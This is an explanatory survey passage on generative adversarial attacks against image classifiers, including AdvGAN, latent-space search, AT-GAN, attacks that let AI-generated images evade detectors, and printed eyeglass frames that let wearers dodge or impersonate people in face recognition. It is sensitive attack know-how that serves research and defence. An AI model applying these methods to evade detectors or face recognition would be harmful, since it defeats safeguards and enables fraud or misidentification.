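The generator $G$ receives a real image $x$ instead of random numbers and outputs a change $G(x)$ to its pixels. The altered image, $x' = x + G(x)$, goes to the discriminator $D$ and to the target classifier $f$. The full loss has three terms, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the last two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

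The attack term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\ell_f(x', t)]$, is the classifier's own loss on the altered image, with the attacker's label $t$ in place of the correct one. It is low when the classifier outputs $t$. The formula has a single $t$ and the generator receives no label as input, so each trained generator targets one label. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's attack loss, which is the highest score among the other labels minus the score for $t$, with negative values set to zero. This loss reaches zero as soon as $t$ has the top score, so widening the margin further does not reduce it.

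The GAN term is the value function of 2014, with altered images in place of generated ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(x + G(x)))]$$

The real images come from the class that the generator is altering, so the discriminator compares altered threes with genuine threes.

The hinge term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\max(0, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c)]$, limits the overall length of the change. It is zero up to a length of $c$ and then grows with the excess, so the generator may exceed $c$ if doing so lowers the other loss terms enough. Changes of the same length can differ greatly in how much they alter each pixel. On MNIST, a change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift all 784 pixels by 0.036. The experiments therefore also used a per-pixel budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST and 8 on the 0–255 scale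 for CIFAR-10.

Xiao and colleagues write the whole problem as $\min_G \max_D \mathcal{L}$, but the discriminator appears only in the GAN term, so the minimax game is between the generator and the discriminator. The target classifier's weights are fixed, so training the generator to fool it is ordinary minimisation, as in any white-box attack.

The attack term still changes the equilibrium the game can reach. With the best possible discriminator, the GAN term is lowest when the altered and real images have the same distribution, as in the original GAN. But if AdvGAN's altered images matched the real ones exactly, the target classifier would label them just as it labels real images and the attack would fail, so the generator has to trade realism against fooling the classifier.

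To see how sharp the conflict is, suppose the classifier outputs $t$ for 98.3% of altered images, the success rate Xiao and colleagues report on MNIST, and for 1% of real images from other classes. The classifier's output alone then separates the two groups almost perfectly, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at least 0.62 nats, against a maximum of 0.69. A discriminator of unlimited capacity would use that difference to tell them apart. The altered images can pass as real only because an actual discriminator misses the patterns the classifier responds to.

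### One training step

A step starts with a batch of clean images. The generator computes a change for each, and the discriminator takes a step up the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$. The altered images then pass through the target classifier, which yields the attack loss. Backpropagation carries this loss back through the classifier to the pixels of $x'$ and leaves the classifier's weights alone. For a single image, the generator's gradient is

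$$\nabla_{\theta_g}\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial \theta_g}\right)^{\!\top}\Big[\nabla_{x'}\ell_f(x', t) + \alpha\,\nabla_{x'}\log(1 - D(x')) + \beta\,\nabla_{G(x)}\max(0, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c)\Big]$$

A targeted PGD attack follows the first gradient in the brackets. AdvGAN uses it to update the generator's weights, so what the generator learns from one image affects how it alters the next.

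The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) can illustrate this. Suppose the generator outputs the same three numbers for every input, starting from zero, and is trained without the discriminator and the hinge. The attacker wants a negative score. On the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), whose score is 0.9, the gradient of the attack loss $\ln(1 + e^{s})$ is 0.71 times the weights, or (1.42, −0.71, 0.71). One gradient descent step of size 0.1 changes the generator's output to (−0.14, 0.07, −0.07), which lowers the score to 0.47. Adding the same output to (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), an input the generator never trained on, lowers its score from 0.70 to 0.27. Two more steps on the first input make both scores negative.

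Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call an attack universal if a single transformation fools the model on most or all inputs. A universal change suits a linear classifier because the classifier's input gradient points in the same direction everywhere. In a deep network, the direction depends on the image, so AdvGAN's generator needs the image as input.

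In practice, Xiao and colleagues trained the discriminator with a squared-error loss instead of a logarithmic one because it makes training more stable. The Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore describes only an idealised version of AdvGAN, but the conflict between matching the data and fooling the classifier remains under any loss.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the discriminator or the target classifier, because the generator alone turns a new image into an adversarial example in one forward pass. Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-white-box. The name can be misleading, since training requires the same access to the target's gradients as PGD. The generator is also trained against one set of weights, so if the owner retrains the classifier, the attack works only as far as it transfers to the new version.

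### When training a generator pays off

Xiao and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds with a trained AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and more than three hours with an attack that optimises each image separately. The AdvGAN figure excludes the time needed to train the generator.

Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, include training in a similar comparison. They calculate the number of images after which a trained attack network has saved time:

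$$N = \left\lceil \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{per-image attack}} - t_{\text{network}}} \right\rceil$$

If AdvGAN's generator took an hour to train, using it would take less total time than the optimisation attack after at most 333 images. It would need at least 60 million images to save time over FGSM, because it is barely faster per image. Training a generator is therefore worthwhile when the alternative is a slow, strong attack and the attacker has many images to alter.

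The measured numbers vary widely for the same reason. Awad and colleagues trained attack networks against four detectors of AI-generated images and compared them with two iterative attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG. A trained network took 13 milliseconds per image whatever the detector. MIG took almost 16 seconds per image on a detector whose gradients are slow to compute, and the time the network saved made up for its training time after 608 images. On the detector with the fastest gradients, MIG took 0.37 seconds per image and the break-even point was 7,956 images. Training took less than two and a half hours on average, but each network was specific to one detector and one source of images, so an attacker would have to train another network to cover a different pair directly.

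### The experiments of 2018

In targeted attacks on MNIST, AdvGAN made the classifier output the attacker's chosen class for 98.3% of images, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator. On CIFAR-10, the success rate against the wider of two target networks was 99.3%. The classifiers were undefended, and the attacker had used their gradients to train the generator. Iterative attacks already commonly achieved similar success rates, and AdvGAN's contribution was to achieve them in one pass through the generator.

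To test whether the results look natural, Xiao and colleagues altered 100 photographs, all of which Inception v3 then gave the wrong label that had been randomly chosen for them. They showed 50 online workers pairs of an original and its altered version, for two seconds each, and asked which was more realistic. In 500 choices, the workers picked the altered version 49.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

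The budget in this study was 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. Changes that small are hard to see whatever the attack. Kurakin and colleagues had already halved the accuracy of the same kind of classifier with FGSM at a budget of 2. Since the workers saw no images from other attacks, the result is good evidence that AdvGAN works with changes too small to see, but little evidence about whether the discriminator made the images more realistic. Comparing AdvGAN with other attacks at the much larger MNIST budget, where the changes are visible, would have tested the discriminator's effect.

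In the black-box variant, the attacker trains a local copy to imitate the target's outputs. The attacker alternates between training the generator against the copy and querying the target on the newly altered images to correct the copy. With a fixed copy, the success rate was 31–87% on MNIST, depending on the target, and 10–13% on CIFAR-10. Updating the copy raised it to at least 90% on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10.

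### Defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues expected AdvGAN's images to fool defended classifiers more often than those of other attacks, because the discriminator keeps them close to the real data. To test this, they made adversarial examples against undefended classifiers and tried them on versions of the same classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. They used three forms of adversarial training. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, against the iterative form, which trains on examples from a repeated gradient attack.

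| Target classifier | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8 | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 |

AdvGAN did best of the three attacks in all but one of the 15 combinations of classifier and defence, the exception being model B under iterative training. But all three attacks mostly failed against the defences, and AdvGAN's success rates fell from more than 90% to between 5.6% and 29.5%.

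The attacker in this test does not know about the defence, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a weaker threat model. Each attack effectively has to transfer to a network with the same architecture but different weights. An attacker who knew of the defence would train the generator directly against the defended classifier, so these figures do not measure how robust the defended classifiers are.

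The setting also favours some attacks over others, so FGSM's win on model B is not very surprising. For both AdvGAN and the optimisation attack, the loss stops improving once the undefended classifier makes a mistake, so the examples may fool that classifier only narrowly and fail against a different network. FGSM always uses the full perturbation allowed. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark of transfer attacks on photographs. Examples from the repeated form of FGSM fooled the network they were made for 99.6% of the time, twice as often as those from the one-step form, but the one-step form did better on a different network, at 54.6% against 36.5%.

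On CIFAR-10, part of the attacks' apparent success may come from images the classifier would have got wrong anyway. All three attacks scored higher against iterative adversarial training than against the simpler forms, although it is the stronger defence. Iterative training lowers accuracy on clean images. Wide networks trained this way at the time misclassified about 13% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, close to the rates of 13.9% for optimisation and 14.9% for FGSM in the table. If those rates count every wrong answer, these two attacks added almost no errors, and AdvGAN added perhaps eight percentage points.

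### The MNIST challenge

The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports a first place "with 92.76% accuracy" in a public contest. This is the defended classifier's accuracy on the attacked digits, so the attack caused errors on at most 7.24% of them. For the contest, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, published the code for an adversarially trained MNIST classifier but kept the weights secret. Entrants could change each pixel by up to 0.3 and tried to lower the classifier's accuracy as much as possible. AdvGAN entered in September 2017 and was in first place when the black-box contest closed in October. The runner-up, a PGD attack on three separately trained copies of the network, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 93.54%.

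Xiao and colleagues also attacked a version of the classifier with publicly available weights. Its accuracy was 88.93% under AdvGAN and 93.66% under PGD. After the contest, Madry and colleagues released the secret weights and opened a second leaderboard, for white-box attacks on them.

| Attack | Classifier | Date of entry | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | public | – | 88.93 |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | formerly secret | Nov 2017 | 92.52 |
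| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | formerly secret | Nov 2017 | 89.62 |
| First-order attack on score differences | formerly secret | May 2018 | 88.85 |
| Square Attack | formerly secret | Jan 2020 | 88.25 |
| Guided Local Attack | formerly secret | Aug 2021 | 88.00 |

AdvGAN's result is for a different set of weights, so its exact rank among the later attacks is unknown. But restarting PGD from 50 random points lowered the accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, which suggests that much of AdvGAN's lead over PGD came from comparing it with a weak version. By the time submissions ended in May 2022, twelve later entries had lowered accuracy below 88.93%, the best by less than one point. AdvGAN was a strong attack for its time, but later attacks that optimise each image separately reached about the same level without training a generator.

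### What the discriminator adds

The best direct evidence that the discriminator helps is that the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 91.1% when Xiao and colleagues removed it. They also tried a loss without a discriminator that penalises the size of every change, however small, which lowered the rate to 86.2%. This loss resembles the one Baluja and Fischer used for their attack networks in 2017. The difference between the two versions without a discriminator shows that leaving small changes unpenalised helps.

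The gain from the discriminator is odd, because the discriminator is meant to make the images realistic, which conflicts with the attack. If training always found the best generator for a given loss, a generator trained on the attack and hinge terms alone would score at least as well on their sum as one trained with the GAN term too, so adding that term could only weaken the attack or leave it unchanged. If the seven-point gain is real, it must come from imperfect training, the choice of weights for the terms or better performance on new images. For example, the discriminator's gradient might steer the generator away from poor solutions early in training. One comparison on one dataset is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

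A follow-up, *AdvGAN++* by Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), keeps the discriminator but replaces the generator's input image with random noise and the features that the target classifier computes in its last convolutional layer. The generator then outputs a complete altered image. Mangla and colleagues reason that these features are more susceptible to attack than pixels. They report success rates against undefended classifiers of 98.4% on MNIST and 97.2% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, compared with 97.9% and 94.7% for AdvGAN.

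This comparison is hard to interpret because AdvGAN++ accepts any wrong label, while the AdvGAN experiments required a chosen one, which is harder to produce. Mangla and colleagues also give no number for the largest change they allowed, and larger changes fool more classifiers. AdvGAN++ is also less convenient than AdvGAN because its generator works from the target's features, so the attacker has to keep part of the target and run it on every image, even after training.

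AdvGAN++ has a clearer lead against adversarially trained classifiers, with success rates of 20% to 43%. The AdvGAN figures in this comparison match those of the original paper, except that the labels for iterative and ensemble training are swapped. AdvGAN++ leads under either labeling, so the error affects only the size of the lead. The examples transferred unevenly to other undefended networks, with success rates ranging from 20% (between two MNIST classifiers) to 89% (from a wide CIFAR-10 network to a narrower one). These results don't show how much the discriminator contributed, because both methods use one.

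Researchers have since treated the discriminator as optional. Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families, and their definition of the family that trains a generator doesn't mention a discriminator. They also found that some published methods in their collection don't beat established baselines under identical conditions, which is a reason to be cautious about gains of a few points between papers. A fair test of AdvGAN's discriminator would compare success and realism with and without it on several datasets, keeping the budget, the generator and the amount of tuning fixed.

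### Learned attacks on detectors of AI-generated images

Awad and colleagues studied attack networks whose target classifier separates real images from generated ones. Such a detector does the same job as a GAN's discriminator but does not learn from the attack. The attack network, which is trained without a separate discriminator, takes an AI-generated image and returns an altered version. Its training loss falls when the frozen detector rates the altered image as real, and rises with the difference from the original.

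Awad and colleagues used four detectors with different architectures and images from five generators, including a GAN, diffusion models and a model that builds images from coarse to fine. They trained a separate attack network for each of the 20 detector-generator pairs. They measured recall, the share of generated images that a detector labels as generated, before and after the attack. The two comparison attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, follow gradients separately for each image, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives average recall in per cent.

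| Condition | No attack | Attack network | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector used for the attack | 90.36 | 0.71 | 1.56 | 0.35 |
| Same detector, after JPEG compression | 55.07 | 32.15 | 0.46 | 2.78 |
| Other detectors | 90.36 | 67.96 | 45.8 | 51.1 |

When the attacker has access to the detector's gradients, all of these attacks almost eliminate its ability to recognise generated images. Ordinary PGD at the same budget reduces recall to 2.9%. The weakness is therefore in the detectors, and a learned attack is only one way to exploit it. The attack network's advantages are speed on large collections and more consistent image quality. MIG and MuMoDIG caused almost no visible change when attacking one detector but visibly degraded the images when attacking others, whereas the quality of the network's output varied much less.

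For most combinations, an attack trained on images from one generator still worked well on images from another, which suggests that the network had learned the detector's weaknesses rather than quirks of the images. The clearest exception was D³, a detector trained on images from several generators. When the attack had been trained on other sources, D³ still recognised 43% of images from BigGAN, the only GAN in the set.

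Transfer between detectors was much less reliable and often worked in only one direction. Attacks trained against a detector called RINE cut the recall of another, GramNet, to 6.2%, even on images from unfamiliar generators. Attacks trained against GramNet left RINE's recall at 96.4%, about the same as without any attack. On average, the two per-image attacks transferred better than the attack network.

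After JPEG compression, the detector the network had trained against recognised 32% of the altered images again, while MIG and MuMoDIG remained almost as effective. But compression alone lowers average recall from 90% to 55%, mainly because it leaves GramNet almost unable to recognise generated images. Some of the apparent evasion after compression is therefore due to a detector failing on compressed images.

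Awad and colleagues list other limits. They used small images of 256 × 256 pixels, did not include watermarks or the processing that particular platforms apply, and measured image quality numerically without asking human viewers. All recall figures use one fixed decision threshold. A detector's owner could move the threshold to catch more generated images, but this would also cause more false alarms, and the figures do not show how much recall it would restore.

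Some detectors have a similar weakness even though they use no trained classifier. They recognise a generated image by how accurately an image generator's encoder and decoder can reproduce it. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, found that small per-image changes substantially weaken three such detectors across all decision thresholds.

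The detector is frozen, like the discriminators in Farnia and Ozdaglar's work, where generators learned to exploit the discriminators but produced ruined pictures. In the detector study, a penalty for departing from the original image keeps the picture recognisable while the attack exploits the detector's errors. In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator would learn from such images at its next update. Awad and colleagues did not test adversarial training or any other defence designed against the attack, so the near-zero recall applies to detectors that stay fixed while the attacker trains.

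## Trained GANs turned into attackers: new images and eyeglass frames

AdvGAN alters an existing image and must keep the change small so that the image's true label stays the same. A GAN trained on the same kind of data can generate new images of a chosen class, so an attacker who has one does not need an original image. The attacker can search for random inputs that make the generator produce images the target classifier gets wrong, or retrain the generator to produce such images every time. Researchers have done both, and one group used retrained generators to design eyeglass frames that fool face recognition.

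### Adversarial examples without an original

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave a definition that does not mention distance. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label people give an image and $f(x)$ the label the classifier gives it. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

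$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The older definition also requires $x$ to lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a test image that the classifier gets right. In Song and colleagues' example of a stop sign, an attacker can put stickers on an existing sign, but can also make a new one with a different font or size that drivers would still recognise.

The definition of an unrestricted adversarial example is broad enough to include a classifier's ordinary mistakes. A network with 98.4% accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits gets 160 of them wrong, and all 160 count. The existence of such examples is therefore unsurprising, but an attacker's ability to produce them on demand matters, especially against classifiers that resist small changes.

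The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) shows how the two definitions differ. Its score on (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.9 and its absolute weights add up to 4, so no change of less than 0.225 per input can flip the answer. Suppose a generator for the positive class turns a random number $z$ into (0.5 − 0.2$z$, 0.2 + 0.1$z$, 0.1). It produces the original input at $z = 0$ and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) at $z = 2$, which scores −0.1. If people still see a member of the positive class there, the classifier is wrong, but the guarantee still holds because the first input has moved by 0.4, which is more than 0.225.

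### Searching the noise vector

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator $g(z, y)$ receives a label $y$ as well as the random numbers $z$. A third network, the auxiliary classifier $c$, learns to name the class of an image, and the generator trains to satisfy both this classifier and the discriminator. Once training ends, all the weights stay fixed. The attacker chooses the class that people should see, $y_s$, and the wrong label that the target classifier should output, $y_t$, and then adjusts only $z$ to minimise

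$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0) - \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ and $c(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to label $y$, and $m$ is the length of the noise vector.

The attack term, $-\log f(y_t \mid \cdot)$, falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The sum penalises noise values that move more than $\varepsilon$ from their random starting point $z^0$. This constrains the generator's input but not the pixels. Its main purpose is to vary the images, because without it every search for a given class might end at the same one. The last term keeps the auxiliary classifier's confidence in $y_s$ high. Song and colleagues hoped that the two classifiers' mistakes would be relatively unrelated, so that the auxiliary classifier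 would still correctly label an image that fooled the target.

The search draws a random $z^0$, takes 100 to 500 gradient steps and checks whether the target classifier makes the desired mistake. If it doesn't, the search starts again from new noise. The gradient passes through the target classifier and then through the generator, so this is a white-box attack. The search doesn't use the discriminator, and no opposing network is trained while it runs.

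In all the MNIST experiments, $\lambda_2$ was zero. The auxiliary classifier helped train the generator but did not constrain the search, so whether an image meant to be a three looked like one depended only on how reliable the generator was.

Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with the same linear argument that motivates FGSM, applied to the noise values instead of the pixels. The argument assumes that every image the generator can produce belongs to its class.

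A second version of the attack also adds a small trainable change to the pixels of the generated image. If a list of test images replaces the generator and the choice of image is fixed, this version becomes much like PGD.

### Certified and adversarially trained classifiers

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no change within a stated budget can alter the classifier's answer. The inputs within that budget form the image's $\varepsilon$-ball. Song and colleagues attacked two certified classifiers. The stronger one, by Kolter and Wong, has such a proof for 94.2% of MNIST digits at a budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, so no attack within the budget can succeed on more than 5.8%. For the other, by Raghunathan and colleagues, the maximum is 35.0%.

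For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that the targeted classifier got wrong and asked online workers to label them. The workers chose the intended digit for 88.8% of the images made against Kolter and Wong's classifier and 86.6% of those made against the other classifier.

These results do not contradict the proofs, as Song and colleagues point out. A certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image. A three in different handwriting is black at many pixels where the certified three is white. It differs by almost the full range at those pixels, so it lies well outside the ball and the proof does not cover it, however similar the two digits look to a person. The 94.2% figure therefore does not measure how hard the classifier is to fool in general.

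The same holds for adversarial training, which offers no proof. The table gives success rates in per cent for three classifiers trained this way. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and the CelebA classifier labels faces as female or male.

| Data | Accuracy on real images | Per-pixel attack | Latent search | Latent search plus pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
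| SVHN | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The columns measure different things. For the per-pixel attacks, which were untargeted, the rate is the share of given test images that they turned into errors. The latent search keeps trying until the classifier makes the chosen mistake, so every image in its columns already fools the classifier. Its rate is the share of those images that people assign to the intended class. The 14.8% of failures on MNIST are therefore images that people did not assign to that class, and the figure does not include starting points that the search abandoned. The table is good evidence that an attacker can produce many images that fool the classifier but not people, but not that the search is eight times as effective as PGD.

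The attacker also had more data than the defender. Song and colleagues trained the GANs on every available image, including the test sets, but trained the classifiers only on the training sets. For SVHN, the GAN was trained on about 630,000 images and the classifier on 73,000.

Per-pixel attacks can also defeat the certified classifiers if the budget is large enough. Song and colleagues raised PGD's budget to 0.31 against one classifier and 0.2 against the other, and it succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They then showed workers an attacked digit beside a real one, a test in which guessing would be right 50% of the time. The workers picked out the PGD digit 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN's digit 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The generated digits were less conspicuous than the heavily altered ones, but people could still usually tell them from real handwriting.

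### Who decides what the image shows

An image altered within a small perturbation budget keeps the correct label of the original. A generated image has no original, so its correct label depends on human judgement and on a GAN that makes mistakes. If the generator is supposed to draw a three but draws something closer to an eight, a classifier that labels it "eight" is right.

The search makes this problem worse because it looks for disagreement between the generator's label and the classifier's. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time and the classifier misreads 1% of the correctly drawn digits. Even without a search, about half of the disagreements would come from the generator's errors.

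Song and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that when the generator and the classifier disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong because it is more sensitive to changes in its input. They prove that for a random linear function with independent, bounded weights, an upper bound on the average change in the outputs grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. If a generator turns 100 noise values into 784 pixels, a classifier turns those pixels into ten scores, and both have the same bound on their weights, the upper bound on the change is roughly 14 times higher for the classifier.

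This argument is weak. Training makes a network's weights depend on each other, and a higher upper bound on the classifier's sensitivity does not show that the classifier is more sensitive. An average over pixels is also a poor measure of whether an image still shows the same digit, since a short stroke can turn a one into a seven while most pixels stay the same.

The labelling study is a much better reply, because it removes the generator's mistakes from the count. Five workers labelled each image, with the option of saying that it showed no valid class, and the majority decided. Their labels were correct for 99.6% of real MNIST digits. Most of the generated images passed, but workers accepted only 48.3% of the 1s made against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and 57.3% of those made against Kolter and Wong's, so for that digit the generator was wrong about as often as the classifier.

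Song and colleagues gave the accepted images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network to networks with ordinary training, which labelled 92.7% to 95.1% of them correctly. They did not intend this as a check on the images, but it is further evidence that the images are mostly clear digits and that the errors are largely specific to the network under attack. This supports the reply but limits the threat, because an attacker without access to the target gains little from images that other networks classify correctly.

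Some accepted images are still ambiguous, since all five workers agreed on only about half of the images. A generated face also doesn't belong to a real person whose sex could settle a split vote.

An attacker can avoid the problem by choosing a task where the correct answer is clear. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) searched the noise vectors of ready-made GANs for company logos that traffic-sign detectors mistake for signs. Any such detection is an error, because a logo on a van is not a traffic sign, whatever its design. To keep the logos natural, they penalised noise vectors whose mean and variance differed from those of the normal distribution used to train the GAN. They also varied the logo's position, size and brightness during the search so that it would still work when printed. They report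 that the logos fooled detectors in the physical world, and that logos made to fool one detector also fooled others.

### AT-GAN: retraining the generator

The latent search has to run again for each image. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, put the effort into a second round of training instead. They train a class-conditional GAN in the usual way, make a copy of its generator and then adjust only the copy's weights. The copy $G_a$ minimises

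$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(f(G_a(z,y)),\, y_t)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert G_o(z,y) + \rho - G_a(z,y)\rVert_2\big]$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy loss, $G_o$ the frozen original generator and $\rho$ a little random noise. The attack term rewards images that the target classifier assigns to the wrong label $y_t$. The distance term keeps each image close to what the original generator would have drawn from the same noise. As in AdvGAN, the target classifier is fixed, but this stage has no discriminator. The frozen generator takes over the job of keeping the images realistic.

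Generating 1,000 MNIST images took 0.2 seconds with AT-GAN, 1.8 seconds with PGD and at least two and a half minutes with the latent search. As with AdvGAN, these times exclude training, and each new target classifier needs a new generator. If the second stage of training took an hour, AT-GAN would take less total time than the latent search after at most about 24,000 images.

The table gives success rates in per cent against some of the classifiers that had trained on PGD examples.

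| Target classifier | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 5.9 | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| MNIST, model D | 81.1 | 44.5 | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, model A | 30.2 | 82.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 10.5 | 90.6 | 98.5 |

AT-GAN beat the latent search on all eleven classifiers of this kind. Song and colleagues had people label the images, but Wang and colleagues did not. They counted an image as a success when the classifier's answer differed from the label given to the generator, even if retraining had turned the image into a clear member of another class. The distance term discourages this, but training may still increase the distance if that lowers the attack loss enough. Wang and colleagues observe that targeted AT-GAN digits have different shapes from the originals. AT-GAN is clearly faster than the search, but its higher success rates are not strong evidence that it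 produces more valid adversarial examples.

Song and colleagues define unrestricted examples to include every realistic image on which people and the classifier disagree. The AT-GAN paper presents its "non-constrained" images as a wider category, but no wider category is possible under that definition. AT-GAN's images are also constrained, because the loss ties each one to an image from the original generator.

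Wang and colleagues argue that AT-GAN's images have almost the same distribution as real data. Their proof wrongly assumes that if each altered image is close to the original one, the two probability densities are close as well. In the earlier example with all real data at 0 and all generated data at $\theta$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for any nonzero $\theta$, however small. The success rates are also evidence against the claim. Model A mislabels 0.9% of real digits and 91.4% of AT-GAN's, which could not happen if the two distributions were nearly the same and the labels were right.

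A defender can use the same generator to produce training data. In *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, a 2023 conference paper made freely available in 2026, Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues (2026) did this for a classifier that recognises nine people by their gait. Adding AT-GAN samples to its small training set made the classifier more robust to FGSM, PGD and three other attacks without lowering its accuracy on real data. They judged the attack samples similar in quality to those of an ordinary generator, which in earlier work had scored only 3.9 on a quality scale from 1 to 9, compared with 8.4 for real recordings.

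### Eyeglass frames that fool face recognition

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, retrained GANs for an attacker who cannot edit the image and can only appear in front of a camera wearing something that doesn't arouse suspicion. The same group had earlier optimised the colours of eyeglass frames directly, but the results did not look much like real frames. Because there is no formula for "inconspicuous", they collected examples of real frames and trained a discriminator to distinguish them from generated ones.

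They call the method adversarial generative nets (AGNs). From 26,520 pictures found online, they kept 8,340 clean shots of eyeglasses and transferred the patterns to one fixed frame shape, using only colours their printer could reproduce. They then trained an ordinary GAN to turn 25 random numbers into a frame pattern.

In the attack stage, the discriminator and the generator take turns to update, as in any GAN. The generator receives one gradient from the discriminator, $d_D$, and another from the fixed face-recognition network, $d_F$, which sees photographs of the attacker with the generated frames pasted on. After scaling the longer gradient down to the length of the shorter, the generator follows

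$$d = \kappa\, d_D + (1-\kappa)\, d_F$$

Sharif and colleagues chose $\kappa = 0.25$, so three quarters of the weight goes to fooling the face recogniser. Training stops as soon as the attack works, or after at most one pass through the frame patterns, because longer runs produced conspicuous patterns.

The pixels covered by the frames can take any printable colour, and the others stay unchanged. The correct label is certain because the researchers know who is wearing the glasses, so the objection about ambiguous generated images does not apply.

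Sharif and colleagues attacked four networks, two built on VGG, a large face-recognition model, and two on OpenFace, a compact one. The smaller version of each recognised ten people and the larger version 143. Ordinary glasses had often confused the networks at first, so the researchers had added pictures with generated, non-adversarial frames to the training data.

In the digital trials, they pasted the frames onto photographs of ten people for each small network and 20 for each large one, with three photographs per person. AGNs always succeeded at dodging (being recognised as anyone else). They succeeded at impersonating a randomly chosen person at least 88% of the time, where success required the network to be more than 92% confident. PGD, limited to the frame area and to changes of at most 0.12 per pixel, succeeded 37% to 85% of the time at dodging and at most 13% at impersonation. The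 group's earlier attack, which had no per-pixel limit, did about as well as AGNs. This suggests that most of the success comes from being free to change the frames completely, and that the GAN's contribution is something other than a higher success rate.

For the physical trials, three of the researchers wore printed eyeglass frames in a windowless room and moved their heads in front of a camera at a fixed distance. Each tried both dodging and impersonation against every network, and each attempt produced about 75 video frames. The table shows averages across the three attackers.

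| Network | Accuracy without attack (%) | Frames dodged (%) | Frames with successful impersonation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| VGG, 143 people | 98 | 99 | 40 |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100 | 94 | 64 |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 86 | 99 | 71 |

Across all networks, dodging worked in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the group's earlier attack, and impersonation worked in 68%, compared with 31%. The impersonation figures overstate the attack's success, because the attacker switched targets when one proved too difficult and needed 22 targets to get the 12 results in the average. The weakest result fooled the network in 3% of frames, and in four of the 12, no frame passed the confidence threshold that a cautious operator would set. Dodging is well established under these conditions, at least for three people in one room, but the success of impersonation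 depends on the target.

In a second set of trials, the lighting ranged from dim, as in a corridor, to bright, as in a shop. Dodging still worked in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. The generator had trained with a model of how light changes the printed colours. Without that model, one attacker's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

The same frames can work for different wearers. Sharif and colleagues trained generators on photographs of 100 people and selected ten patterns. In digital tests, 92% of the remaining people could dodge the larger VGG network with at least one of the ten, and 94% could dodge the larger OpenFace network. Attacks transferred mainly from VGG to OpenFace. Frames made against a VGG network fooled the OpenFace network of the same size in at least 63% of digital attempts, while frames made against OpenFace fooled VGG in no more than 12%.

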